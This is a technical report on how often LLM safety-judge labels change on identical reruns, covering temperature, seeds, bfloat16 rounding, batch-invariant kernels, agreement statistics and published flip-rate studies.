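# Rerun stability of LLM judge labels, and how to separate drift from cohort effects

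## What a judge label is and what can change it

An LLM judge is a language model that reads a response and assigns it a label or score according to a written rubric. Safety evaluations use judges to sort a tested model's responses into categories such as safe and unsafe, or refused and complied, because one benchmark run can produce tens of thousands of responses, too many for people to read. The share of responses labeled unsafe is then the main result.

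Anyone who compares unsafe rates from two evaluations assumes the judge would label the same answer the same way both times. It usually does, but some labels change even when the evaluator changes nothing, and a provider can update the judge model without notice. So when the unsafe rate rises, the tested model may have become less safe, the judge may have become stricter, or a few borderline answers may have been labeled differently by chance.

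### From one item to an unsafe rate

An item is a fixed pair of a prompt and a response. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests from the public test sets AdvBench and HarmBench to four small language models and kept the answers. Suppose one request asks for a passage from a copyrighted book, and the tested model supplies two sentences with a warning. The judge receives the request, the answer and an instruction to pick exactly one of three labels. REFUSE means the model clearly declined, PARTIAL means it gave a hedged answer with warnings, and COMPLY means it gave substantive help.

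The judge replies in free text. A short program searches the reply for the three words and stores the first one it finds as the label. If none appears, the item drops out of the analysis, which happened in fewer than 0.1% of Larsen's cases.

To turn three-way labels into an unsafe rate, the evaluator, not the judge, has to decide whether PARTIAL counts as safe. Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Larsen's two judges, labeled 2,915 of 35,005 answers from two of the tested models COMPLY and 3,954 PARTIAL. The unsafe rate is 8.3% if PARTIAL counts as safe and 19.6% if it counts as unsafe.

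A formatting error in the judge's output can also change an item's recorded outcome between two passes, even when the judge's assessment of the answer stays the same. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, asked the judge for a small structured record with a verdict and a rationale, and excluded 4.6% of 28,812 judgments because the program could not read them. The grading script in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) instead records a failed judge call as "safe", which could make a model look safer than it is.

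### Temperature, seed and pinning

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next, and the serving software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = exp(*z*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score of token *i* and *T* is the temperature. Suppose the judge can choose between only two tokens for its verdict, "safe" with a score of 2 and "unsafe" with a score of 1. The probability of "safe" is 73% at temperature 1 and 88% at temperature 0.5, and it approaches 100% as the temperature approaches zero. Temperature 0 is the usual way to request greedy decoding, in which the software always takes the highest-scoring token. Many judges write a rationale before the verdict, so one different word early in the rationale can also change the label.

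The seed is the starting number of the pseudo-random generator that makes the draw. The same scores, temperature and seed give the same token. Greedy decoding involves no draw, so the seed has no effect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, ran its judge at temperature 1.0 and gave each item a separate seed, equal to the run's seed times 100,000 plus ten times the item's position in the list. Shuffling the list changes the seed for most items, so a same-seed rerun under that scheme also has to keep the items in the same order.

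Evaluators do not always set these values, and sometimes they cannot. Tamba (2026), in *Necessary but Not Sufficient*, examined aisev, the open-source safety evaluation code of Japan's AI Safety Institute, and found that the code calls its judge without a temperature or a seed, so the provider's default temperature of 1.0 applies. *Beyond Unit Tests* (2026), which tested automatic grading of student notebooks, used gpt-5 models that accept no temperature below 1. Tamba also notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 have dropped the temperature setting. Evaluators who use these models cannot follow the common advice to run the judge at temperature 0.

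Pinning means fixing the exact version of the judge. How much it keeps fixed depends on who runs the model. A locally served judge is an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download) that runs on the evaluator's own hardware and serving software. The evaluator can fix the weights file and the software version and keep both for years. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, pinned six open-weight judges by revision hash, which identifies one exact version of the model files. *aipsy-judge* (2026) gives a different reason to use local judges: a safety evaluation that depends on a vendor's model inherits that vendor's blind spots.

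A hosted judge runs on a provider's machines, and the evaluator sees only the model name they send and the text they get back. Some names identify a dated snapshot, while others are aliases that the provider can point at a newer version. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) requested four hosted judges by alias and counted them as pinned because the version reported by the provider's server stayed constant throughout the study. A constant reported version is a weaker guarantee than a hash, and it helps only while that version remains available. The platform withdrew an older Gemini Pro snapshot during the study, which prevented a planned comparison with it.

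### The label as a function

All of this fits in one line:

label = *f*(item, judge model, judge prompt, serving state, seed, date)

The judge prompt here means everything the evaluator specifies for the call: the instructions, rubric, label names and settings such as temperature. The serving state is the hardware, the serving software and any other requests the machine is processing at the same time.

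Published definitions are narrower. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) defines the verdict as a function of the safety policy and the record of what an AI agent did. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) adds the prompt template and the judge's settings, and treats the verdict as random even when all of these are fixed. Neither definition includes the date, which does little harm in a study that runs in one sitting. The date matters only as a proxy for changes that the evaluator cannot see, such as a new version behind an old name or a new kind of chip in the data centre. It should make no difference for a locally served judge with frozen weights, software and hardware.

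The wording of the judge prompt is a separate factor because small edits change labels substantially. Zhang applied twelve prompts with the same definition of harm to the same answers, using one judge model, and the harmful-response rate of DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Label names also matter. When the judge in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) received neutral codes instead of descriptive label names, with the definitions unchanged, it never used the code for one of the categories. A rerun therefore has to repeat the prompt exactly, since paraphrasing it makes the rerun a different experiment.

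| Kind of rerun | Item | Judge model | Judge prompt | Serving state | Seed | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate, local judge | fixed | fixed | fixed | fixed, except for other requests in progress | fixed | same |
| Immediate, hosted judge | fixed | fixed by name | fixed | unknown | fixed if the provider allows it | same |
| Later, hosted judge | fixed | fixed by name | fixed | unknown | fixed if the provider allows it | different |
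| Replacement of the judge | fixed | different | fixed | usually different | fixed at most in name | often different |
| New responses | different | fixed | fixed | as for an immediate rerun | fixed | same or different |

In the later rerun, which is the temporal-rerun arm of a study, the same judge labels the same items again at a later date. For a hosted judge, it differs from an immediate rerun in only one column, which includes any changes the provider made in the meantime but doesn't identify them.

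### Four reasons for a changed label

Rerun noise is the difference in labels between passes when nobody has deliberately changed anything. Its sources include random sampling above temperature 0 and, at temperature 0, small numerical differences in the model's computations. Weng and colleagues call it jitter. They run the identical prompt three times at temperature 0, measure the share of pairs that disagree, and subtract it from the flip rate they see after rewording the safety policy. This noise has no lasting direction, so a label that changes from safe to unsafe in one pass may change back in the next.

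Judge drift is a lasting change in how a nominally unchanged judge labels the same items. A judge is nominally unchanged if the evaluator's records show the same model name and prompt on both labelling dates. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses the term more broadly. It counts a rewritten scoring prompt as drift, and its test of a "silent version bump" replaces gemini-3.1-pro with a 3.5-flash model. Under the narrower definition, neither case is drift when the evaluator knows about the change, because the judge then has a different model name or prompt on record. If a provider makes the same model swap behind an unchanged alias, the result is drift, as far as anyone outside can tell. If the provider later discloses the swap, the case moves into the next category.

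A judge-cohort effect is a label difference caused by using a different set or generation of judge models. In a clear example from Larsen's data, Llama 3.1 70B labelled 5.6% of 35,005 answers COMPLY, while Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled 8.3% of the same answers COMPLY. In 940 cases, Haiku recorded compliance where Llama recorded a refusal. Some of the disagreement is rerun noise, since Haiku ran at the default temperature of 1.0, but noise alone would not shift the labels so consistently towards COMPLY.

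The last cause lies outside the judge. A response-cohort effect is a label difference that arises because the judge labelled a different group of responses. The new group may come from a newer model, from other prompts, or from a second attempt by the same model. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* reports an example of the last case, in which the same four model files were run twice, with greedy decoding both times. One run gave 14, 25, 11 and 20 unsafe answers out of 200, and the other ranked the four models in a different order. On a separate set of 200 reasoning problems, only 11 to 32 answers were identical in both runs. Anyone who regenerates the answers before rerunning the judge has changed the items being labelled, and can't tell how much of the label difference comes from the judge.

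"Cohort" has no settled meaning in this field. It can mean a panel of judges that vote together, a generation of judge models or a group of tested models. *JAF* (2026), which proposes judging related cases jointly, uses it for a batch of items, such as all the security issues in one customer's account. This report uses the word only in two terms. A judge cohort is the set of models that did the labelling, and a response cohort is the set of labelled responses.

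### Flip rate, raw agreement and kappa

The flip rate is the share of items whose label differs between two passes. Raw agreement is the share whose label stays the same, so a flip rate of 6% means a raw agreement of 94%.

Other papers use "flip rate" for other quantities. If a judge labels an item safe seven times and unsafe three times, Yagubyan counts the share of trials outside the majority, or 30%. Larsen counts a prompt as flipped if any of its labels differ, so this item counts in full, and adding runs can raise the rate but never lower it. The share of label pairs that disagree, which estimates how often two single passes would differ, is 21 out of 45, or 47%. Readers need to check which quantity each paper computed before comparing published flip rates.

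Raw agreement has a weakness that matters for safety work. When nearly all responses are safe, two passes agree on most items even if the unsafe labels fall at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is the raw agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance from how often each pass uses each label. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here is an invented example with 100 items.

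| | Second pass: unsafe | Second pass: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First pass: unsafe | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| First pass: safe | 3 | 93 | 96 |
| Total | 4 | 96 | 100 |

Raw agreement is 94%. Chance agreement is 0.04 × 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.96 = 0.923, so kappa is (0.940 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.22. Only one of the four responses that the first pass labelled unsafe received that label again. Comparing the unsafe rates alone would not reveal this, because the rate is 4% on both passes. If the 100 items had split evenly between safe and unsafe, with the same six disagreements, kappa would have been 0.88.

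Real judges show the same pattern. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges the same answers in six languages. On whether financial and similar advice was safe, the judge Command-A agreed with itself 98.67% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was 0.09. These figures compare translations, so they don't measure agreement between identical reruns. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* reports two identical reruns, with 96.7% and 93.3% agreement and kappas of 0.95 and 0.91. Those figures imply that chance agreement was about a third or less, because no single label dominated.

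Kappa can also be misleading when there are very few unsafe items, because one or two flips can change it a lot. When a judge gives every item the same label on both passes, kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore report raw agreement beside kappa. For a safety benchmark, the table of counts is also worth printing, since it shows directly how many items labeled unsafe on the first pass were labeled unsafe again on the second.

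None of these measures tests whether a label is correct. A judge that answers "safe" to everything has a flip rate of zero and misses every dangerous response. Mistral-Small 3.2 behaved similarly in Zhang and Yang's experiment, giving 93% of research proposals the same score and continuing to do so when they varied the temperature. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* had its judge grade the same saved answers five times, and it claims repeatability on those fixed answers but not agreement with human labels. Measuring correctness requires a reference from outside the judge, so *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) measures the two properties separately, using an F1 score (which combines missed cases and false alarms) for correctness and agreement statistics for stability over repeated runs.

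## Why the same seed can give a different label

The seed affects only the random draw of each token, not the scores (logits) that the model computes beforehand. Those scores can differ slightly between two passes over the same item, sometimes by enough to change the label.

### What the seed controls

Greedy decoding doesn't sample randomly, so the seed has no effect. Two greedy passes can disagree only if the token scores changed between them.

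Above temperature 0, the seed fixes the random numbers used for sampling but not the probabilities of the labels. Suppose the judge gives "safe" a score of 10 and "unsafe" a score of 9. At temperature 1 the probability of "safe" is 73.1%, so the software draws a number between 0 and 1 and writes "safe" if the number is below 0.731. On a rerun, a rounding difference lowers the "safe" score to 9.9375, and the probability falls to 71.9%. If the seed produces a draw of 0.725, the first run gives "safe" and the rerun gives "unsafe". About one seed in 80 produces a draw between the two probabilities.

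Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* that a different order of computation can also alter the sequence of random numbers, even when the seed is fixed. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a fix for one such case in SGLang, an open-source engine for running language models. PyTorch's standard sampling function can return different tokens when the mix of requests changes. SGLang's replacement derives the random numbers from a hash of the seed, so the same scores and seed always give the same token.

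### Why the scores change

Most language models run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that keeps two or three significant digits. Every addition rounds its result, so the order of the additions can change the total. Yuan and colleagues give the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. Near 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0078 apart. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so adding 1.0 rounds the total up to 1.0078. If 1.0 comes first, each small number is added separately and is less than half the gap, so the total rounds back to 1.0 each time. In 32-bit arithmetic, both orders give the same result.

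To produce one token, a judge model computes many sums, some with thousands of terms, using small GPU programs called kernels. When a kernel processes many requests together (a large batch), it can give each processor core whole sums. With a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum across several cores and adds up the partial results. This changes the order in which the numbers are added, which can slightly change the total.

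*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, Thinking Machines Lab, September 2025) identifies changing batch sizes as the main reason hosted models give varying answers at temperature 0. Other people's requests determine the server's load, which determines the batch size. In standard kernels, the order of additions depends on the batch size, so the same request can give different numbers depending on which other requests the server processes with it. A kernel that gives the same numbers regardless is called batch-invariant.

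He argued against the common explanation, also given by Yuan and colleagues, that outputs vary because parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. He multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got bit-for-bit identical results. The disagreement matters in practice because if thread timing were the cause, a judge running alone on one machine would still vary. *Vega-Fafnir* (Khan and Kumar R, 2026) provides a good test. They ran a small Qwen3 model greedily, one request at a time, and every output was identical when they repeated 60 prompts. When they processed prompts in batches of four, 104 of 150 outputs differed from the single-request versions.

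Like batch size, padding alone can change outputs. When Khan and Kumar R padded each prompt to a standard length, 102 of their 150 outputs changed. *God Does Not Play Dice* (2026), a study of released kernels, traces batch dependence to automatic tuning and to rules that select a kernel by input shape. However, Nagisettygari (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found that some input shapes are batch-invariant by accident. A quick test on prompts of one length can therefore make a judge look perfectly repeatable when it is so only at that length.

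### How one rounding step changes a label

Between 8 and 16, bfloat16 values lie 0.0625 apart. A score between 12 and 12.0625 rounds to whichever is nearer, and the midpoint is 12.03125. The invented example below shows three greedy passes over one borderline item.

| Pass | "unsafe" before rounding | "unsafe" stored | "safe" before rounding | "safe" stored | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12.032 | 12.0625 | 12.030 | 12.0000 | unsafe |
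| Second | 12.030 | 12.0000 | 12.030 | 12.0000 | tie |
| Third | 12.030 | 12.0000 | 12.032 | 12.0625 | safe |

A change of 0.002 before rounding becomes a full rounding step afterwards. The second pass produces a tie, so the label depends on how the software breaks it, for instance by choosing the token that comes first in the vocabulary, regardless of the answer under review.

Near-ties are common in long outputs. In *Exact on Paper*, Rane (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answer 3,380 benchmark questions. In 38% of the outputs, the two highest-scoring tokens were exactly tied at least once.

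A wide gap between the top two scores protects the choice. As *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026) shows, the top token cannot change if

2 × (largest error in any score) < (top score − second score)

because in the worst case the leader falls by the full error and the runner-up rises by the same amount. If no score moves by more than one step of 0.0625, any gap above 0.125 is safe. The same study found that the size of the numerical error was about the same whether or not two outputs diverged, while the gaps differed by orders of magnitude.

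Real errors can exceed one rounding step. In all 296 cases where Khan and Kumar R recorded an output first departing from the reference, the gap between the top two tokens' scores was 0.375 or less. Only about one token position in nine had a gap that small. *MarginGate* (2026) therefore recomputes only the small-gap positions with a deterministic method. For Llama-3.1-8B, rechecking 18.56% of the decoding steps was enough to make whole outputs repeat. A judge should therefore keep its label on clear-cut items but may change it on borderline ones.

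More precise arithmetic makes the errors smaller. Nagisettygari measured disturbances eight times larger in bfloat16 than in float16, which is also a 16-bit format but has three more bits for the digits. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) compared several formats with 32-bit arithmetic on 500 prompts. The greedy token changed on 0.6% of prompts in float16, on 1.2% to 1.8% in bfloat16, and on 4.4% when the model's weights had 8 bits each.

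Yuan and colleagues tested 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, all with greedy decoding. Across these combinations, one reasoning model's accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points in bfloat16 and zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Each of the contest's 30 problems is worth more than three percentage points, but the difference between the formats is still large. Yuan and colleagues recommend 32-bit computation for reporting a single greedy run.

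### From a changed token to a changed label

When a judge replies with a single token, only a near-tie at that token can change the label. If it writes a rationale first, a near-tie at any token of the rationale can also change the label, because every later token depends on the text before it. Horace He asked a large Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The first 102 tokens were the same every time. From the next token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". In total, the model produced 80 different answers.

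The risk grows with length. In Khan and Kumar R's test of speculative decoding, a technique that checks several guessed tokens at once, 32% of outputs had diverged from the reference after 64 tokens and 60% after 128. A constant risk of 0.7% per token roughly fits these figures:

share diverged after *n* tokens = 1 − (1 − 0.007)ⁿ

If each token has a 0.7% chance of differing between runs, a one-token verdict would differ 0.7% of the time, while the wording would differ somewhere in 36% of 64-token outputs, 59% of 128-token outputs and 75% of 200-token rationales. The model behind these figures was very small, and they count any difference in wording, so they show how the risk grows with length but don't predict how often labels flip.

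Most differences in wording don't change the conclusion. When Rane restarted the engine and repeated the same greedy run, 24.56% of the texts changed, but only 3.01% of the final answers and 1.38% of the grades (right or wrong) did. The mathematics problems with the longest derivations had the most grade changes. In one word problem, the model correctly answered 26 in all three restarts. Rane then turned on prefix caching, which reuses stored computations for text that several prompts share. The new output matched the earlier one for the first 46% of its characters, then included an extra word in a restated sentence and ended with the answer 13. A judge's rationale could go wrong in the same way, although Rane tested a model answering questions, not a judge.

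The last step is the parser, the program that extracts the label from the judge's reply. *Non-Determinism of “Deterministic” LLM System Settings in Hosted Environments* (Atıl, Aykent and colleagues, 2025) measures agreement separately for raw outputs and extracted answers, because a parser usually discards harmless differences in wording. But a parser can also turn a harmless difference into a changed label. Larsen's parser stores the first label word it finds. If a judge replied "REFUSE, the answer gives no help" on one pass and "The answer does not COMPLY, so REFUSE" on the next, that parser would record a refusal and then compliance. A slightly longer rationale can also reach the output limit before the verdict, leaving no label to extract. Evaluators who keep the raw replies can distinguish these cases from a real change in the verdict.

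### When a local judge should repeat exactly

A locally served judge under greedy decoding should return identical text if the evaluator keeps these things the same:

- the weights file and the number format
- the engine and its version, including libraries such as PyTorch
- the type and number of GPUs
- the chat template, which wraps the judge prompt in the markers the model expects
- the batch conditions, unless the kernels are batch-invariant

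The chat template is easy to overlook because it comes with the model files. A template that inserts the current date would change the judge's input every day.

Batch conditions are the hardest to hold constant. Even when the same requests are sent in the same order, the batches can differ, because the engine forms them as earlier requests finish. This is why Rane's restarts changed so many texts. Shuffling the order as well raised the share of changed texts to 29.00% and the share of changed grades to about 1.7%. Any two of the three restarts differed on between 25 and 62 of the 3,380 grades, so a single rerun gives only a rough estimate of the noise.

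One remedy is to send requests one at a time. SGLang's developers advise turning off the prefix cache as well, and call the result "mostly deterministic". Caching is especially likely to affect judges because every call contains the same rubric, and earlier requests determine whether the engine recomputes it or reuses a cached copy.

The other remedy is to use batch-invariant kernels, which add numbers in the same order regardless of the batch. With He's kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In Rane's experiment, the kernels removed every difference caused by restarts, reordering and seven serving features, including prefix caching and speculative decoding. In such a setup, no labels should flip on a rerun.

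The two major open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang, now offer an optional mode in which a reply does not depend on the other requests in its batch. In vLLM, users turn it on by setting VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT to 1. The feature is still in beta, and *Batch Invariance*, a page in vLLM's current documentation, lists the supported hardware and the models on which the developers have verified it. SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* describes a similar mode that works with three implementations of the attention computation. Both modes also work above temperature 0. SGLang's mode uses a seed of 42 unless the user supplies another, so identical requests get identical replies.

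Batch-invariant kernels are slower, and the measured cost varies a lot.

| Source | Setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab | Qwen3-8B in vLLM, 1,000 short outputs | 42 seconds instead of 26 (55 before improvements) |
| LMSYS | Qwen3-8B in SGLang, 256 requests of varying length | 34.35% slower on average |
| Rane | Qwen3 4B in vLLM 0.33.0, on a GPU shared with other jobs | about 4% slower |

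The first two figures date from September 2025 and Rane's is more recent, but the models, hardware and workloads differ, so the table doesn't show how much the kernels have improved. Rane also treats the 4% as only indicative because the GPU was shared.

Thinking Machines Lab notes that different GPUs or PyTorch versions may give different numbers, even when each is consistent from run to run. Large judges often need several GPUs, and each GPU then computes part of every sum. vLLM keeps the order of these additions fixed as the batch changes, but *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that batch-invariant kernels don't make a model's results on two GPUs match its results on four.

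The kernels also don't prevent grades from changing when the precision changes. With the kernels on, Rane stored the model's cached values for earlier tokens in 8 bits instead of 16, and 3.91% of grades changed. An evaluator who makes that switch between two passes to save memory has changed the serving state, even though the weights file is the same.

With a hosted judge the evaluator controls almost none of this, and how often such judges change their labels is a matter for measurement.

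### What batching and hardware do to safety labels

Two projects measured how serving conditions affect safety results. Both changed how the tested model was served, not how the judge was served. In the label function, the item changed because the model wrote a different answer. The numerical mechanism would affect a judge too, but the rates below are not flip rates for judges.

*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) combines four studies. The first ran three small models with greedy decoding on safety prompts and on knowledge and reasoning questions under different batch conditions. Batching changed 0.51% of the safety labels and 0.14% of the capability labels, which suggested that refusals were unusually fragile.

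Most of that signal came from the automatic scoring that produced the labels. A reviewer read 63 candidate flips and found only 17 genuine changes in behaviour. In the other 46, the scoring program had changed the label because of a harmless difference, such as a refusal in different words. Kadadekar puts the corrected rate at about 0.16% of all items. Only one person did the review, so that figure is approximate too.

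The apparent weakness of refusals also did not generalise. Across 15 models, safety and capability labels flipped at nearly the same rate (a ratio of 0.94). Flip rates for individual models ranged from 0.00% to 2.39%, and the models whose text changed most under batching also had the most safety flips. The direction of the flips varied too. In this larger study, 159 labels changed from compliance to refusal and 81 from refusal to compliance. Another study varied which other requests shared the batch. It found no overall effect, though it could detect only effects of 4.7 percentage points or more, and 28 of its 31 flips were towards unsafe answers.

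The last of Kadadekar's studies tested the cause directly by running 55 items whose labels had already changed once. Each was run twice on the same hardware, with standard and with batch-invariant kernels. The standard kernels produced 22 label flips and 25 changed texts, and the batch-invariant kernels produced neither. The 22 flips don't show how often labels flip in general, because the items were selected for having flipped before. But the comparison is strong evidence that batch-dependent arithmetic caused the flips.

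Changing the infrastructure has much larger effects than changing the batch. *DriftBench* (Vitale, 2026) collected 236,985 prompt-response pairs from five models on four types of GPU, with three serving engines and three levels of precision, all at temperature 0 and seed 42. When the infrastructure changed, an average of 7.97% of safety results flipped, compared with 16.74% for mathematics and 0.09% for code.

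In one case Vitale moved Llama 3.1 8B from an H100 GPU with 16-bit arithmetic to a B200 with 8-bit arithmetic, and 124 of 520 safety labels (23.85%) flipped. One answer began with the same refusal on both systems, but on the B200 the model then gave five steps for the attack it had just declined to explain. Because the GPU and the precision changed together, it is unclear which mattered more.

Sixty-five answers changed from safe to unsafe and 59 from unsafe to safe, so the unsafe rate rose by only 1.15 percentage points.

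Vitale also tried to predict the flips from earlier measurements. The predictions explained 91% of the variation for a type of GPU left out of the training data, but only 48% for an engine left out, and Vitale concludes that every change of engine requires a new measurement. If a local judge's engine is upgraded between two labelling dates, the cautious course is to treat the upgrade as a change to the judge's serving state and label the same saved answers under both versions before comparing rates.

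## How often labels change on an identical rerun

Tamba measured rerun flips in aisev, the Japanese safety evaluation code, where a judge reads a tested model's answer and returns pass or fail. Developers may rely on this verdict when deciding whether to deploy a model. Tamba ran the judge 20 times with the code's own settings, which leave the temperature at the provider's default of 1.0. Items near the line between pass and fail changed verdict across these identical runs, and disagreement on a single item reached about 50%. An evaluator can learn almost nothing about such an item from one run, because it passes about as often as it fails.

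Tamba then set the temperature to 0. The strictest condition also set top-k to 1, which restricts sampling to the highest-scoring token. Flips became rarer, but one or two of seven borderline items still got different verdicts on different passes. The experiment used 690 calls across two providers, three model tiers and five sampling configurations.

Seven items chosen for being borderline can't give a flip rate for a whole benchmark. One or two flips in seven items is a rate of 14% to 29%. If 5% of a benchmark's items were equally borderline and the rest never flipped, about 1% of all items would change. That estimate depends on the 5% share, which differs between benchmarks and which few evaluators know for their own. Tamba recommends that evaluation code report how much the judge's labels vary across identical reruns alongside the scores, because noise in a single run can be mistaken for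 a safety property.

### Many passes over the same questions

Yagubyan ran more passes per item, on general tasks such as writing, coding and reasoning. Two judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compared two answers to each of 29 questions through OpenAI's API and picked the better one or declared a tie. Each judged every pair 50 times at temperature 1 and 10 times at temperature 0.

At temperature 1, an average of 13.3% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and 13.9% of GPT-4.1-mini's differed from the majority verdict on the same question. These averages are rough because there were only 29 questions, and the confidence intervals run from about 8% to 20%. At temperature 0, the averages were 2.8% and 7.9%.

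Yagubyan concludes from the results at temperature 1 that about one in seven evaluations would change on a rerun. The true figure is probably higher, because two single passes disagree more often than one pass departs from the majority. If a pass departs from the majority 13.6% of the time on average, the chance that a rerun changes a verdict is between 14% and 24%, depending on how the flips are spread across the questions.

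These reruns were also not quite identical. Yagubyan shuffled which answer came first on every trial, so a judge that favours the first answer looks unstable even if it always returns the same verdict for the same prompt. This matters most at temperature 0, where GPT-4.1-mini's flips came from only seven of the 29 questions, an average flip rate of about 33% on those seven. If a verdict depended only on the order, the flip rate over ten shuffled trials would be about 38%. Yagubyan attributes the flips that remain at temperature 0 to batching and floating-point effects at the provider, but order effects could account for much of them. Ten more trials with the order fixed would have separated the two causes.

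The answer pairs were designed to be hard to judge. Both answers to each question were good, with average scores of 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10. Yagubyan expects fewer flips when one answer is clearly better.

Labels can also change on a rerun when the evaluator makes them by applying a cutoff to a judge's score. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) took 30 prompt-response pairs at three levels of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and ran its judge five times on each pair at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. If the scores were whole numbers, an average of 0.07 would result from about five of the 30 pairs having one score that differed from the other four by a point. At temperature 1, any item within a point of the cutoff could easily fall on either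 side of it.

In the same experiment, the judge's average scores had a rank correlation of about 0.88 with the intended level at all three temperatures. Each average combined five passes, which removes much of the noise, so the correlation doesn't show that a single pass at temperature 1 would track the level as well.

### Safety judges at temperature 0

In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) reran 11 judges on safety questions at temperature 0. Human annotators wrote 576 prompts on misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexually explicit content and child sexual abuse material. For each of 2,303 pairs of answers to the same prompt, the judges picked the safer answer or declared a tie.

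| Judge | Votes changed on a rerun | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 5.7% | 0.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.2% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| Command R | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Command R Plus | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Mistral Large | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.0% | 0.0% |

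GPT-4 Turbo's 5.7% would be about 130 pairs if the rerun covered all of them. The right-hand column shows how often one tested model beat another. It barely changed because votes that switched in opposite directions nearly cancelled out. Model size didn't predict stability. The larger Llama 3 model changed its votes 14 times as often as the smaller one, while the larger Command R model changed fewer votes than the smaller one.

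All of these judges date from 2024 or earlier. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested newer ones in March and April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They reran 17 hosted judges three to five times at temperature 0 on answer pairs from MT-Bench, which covers general conversation, and JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. They also turned off response caching, which can return the stored reply to an earlier identical request and so make a judge look perfectly repeatable when it has run only once.

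Norman and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha across the passes, so their figures aren't flip rates. On MT-Bench, alpha ranged from 0.888 for MiniMax M2.7 to 0.992 for Qwen 3 8B. Single runs agreed with the majority verdict 96.9% of the time on average, and 95.0% on JudgeBench. Newer judges weren't reliably more stable. GPT-4o-mini, released in 2024, had an alpha of 0.959 on MT-Bench, while GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had 0.889.

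According to Norman and colleagues, Stureborg and colleagues' *Large Language Models Are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) and Haldar and Hockenmaier's *Rating Roulette* (2025) found that LLM judges repeated the same verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% of the time at temperature 1. The agreement rates for the two identical reruns in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* fall within that range.

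At temperature 0, hosted judges mostly change between 0% and 8% of their verdicts, and the rate has to be measured for each judge. At temperature 1, the rate can be several times higher.

### Tests that resemble an identical rerun

Several studies use the words "seed" or "self-consistency" for tests that answer a different question.

At temperature 0, changing the seed should make no difference, so runs with different seeds are effectively identical reruns. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn et al., 2026) included such reruns in its comparison of human and machine grading on a mock Thai bar exam. Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro each scored the same 15 essays three times at temperature 0, with seeds 44, 45 and 46, for 135 judgments in all. Fifteen essays are too few to establish that a judge is stable. Even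 if a judge repeated all 15 scores exactly, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of essays whose scores change would be 18%. Pooling the three judges would lower that limit to about 6%, but only if they are equally stable.

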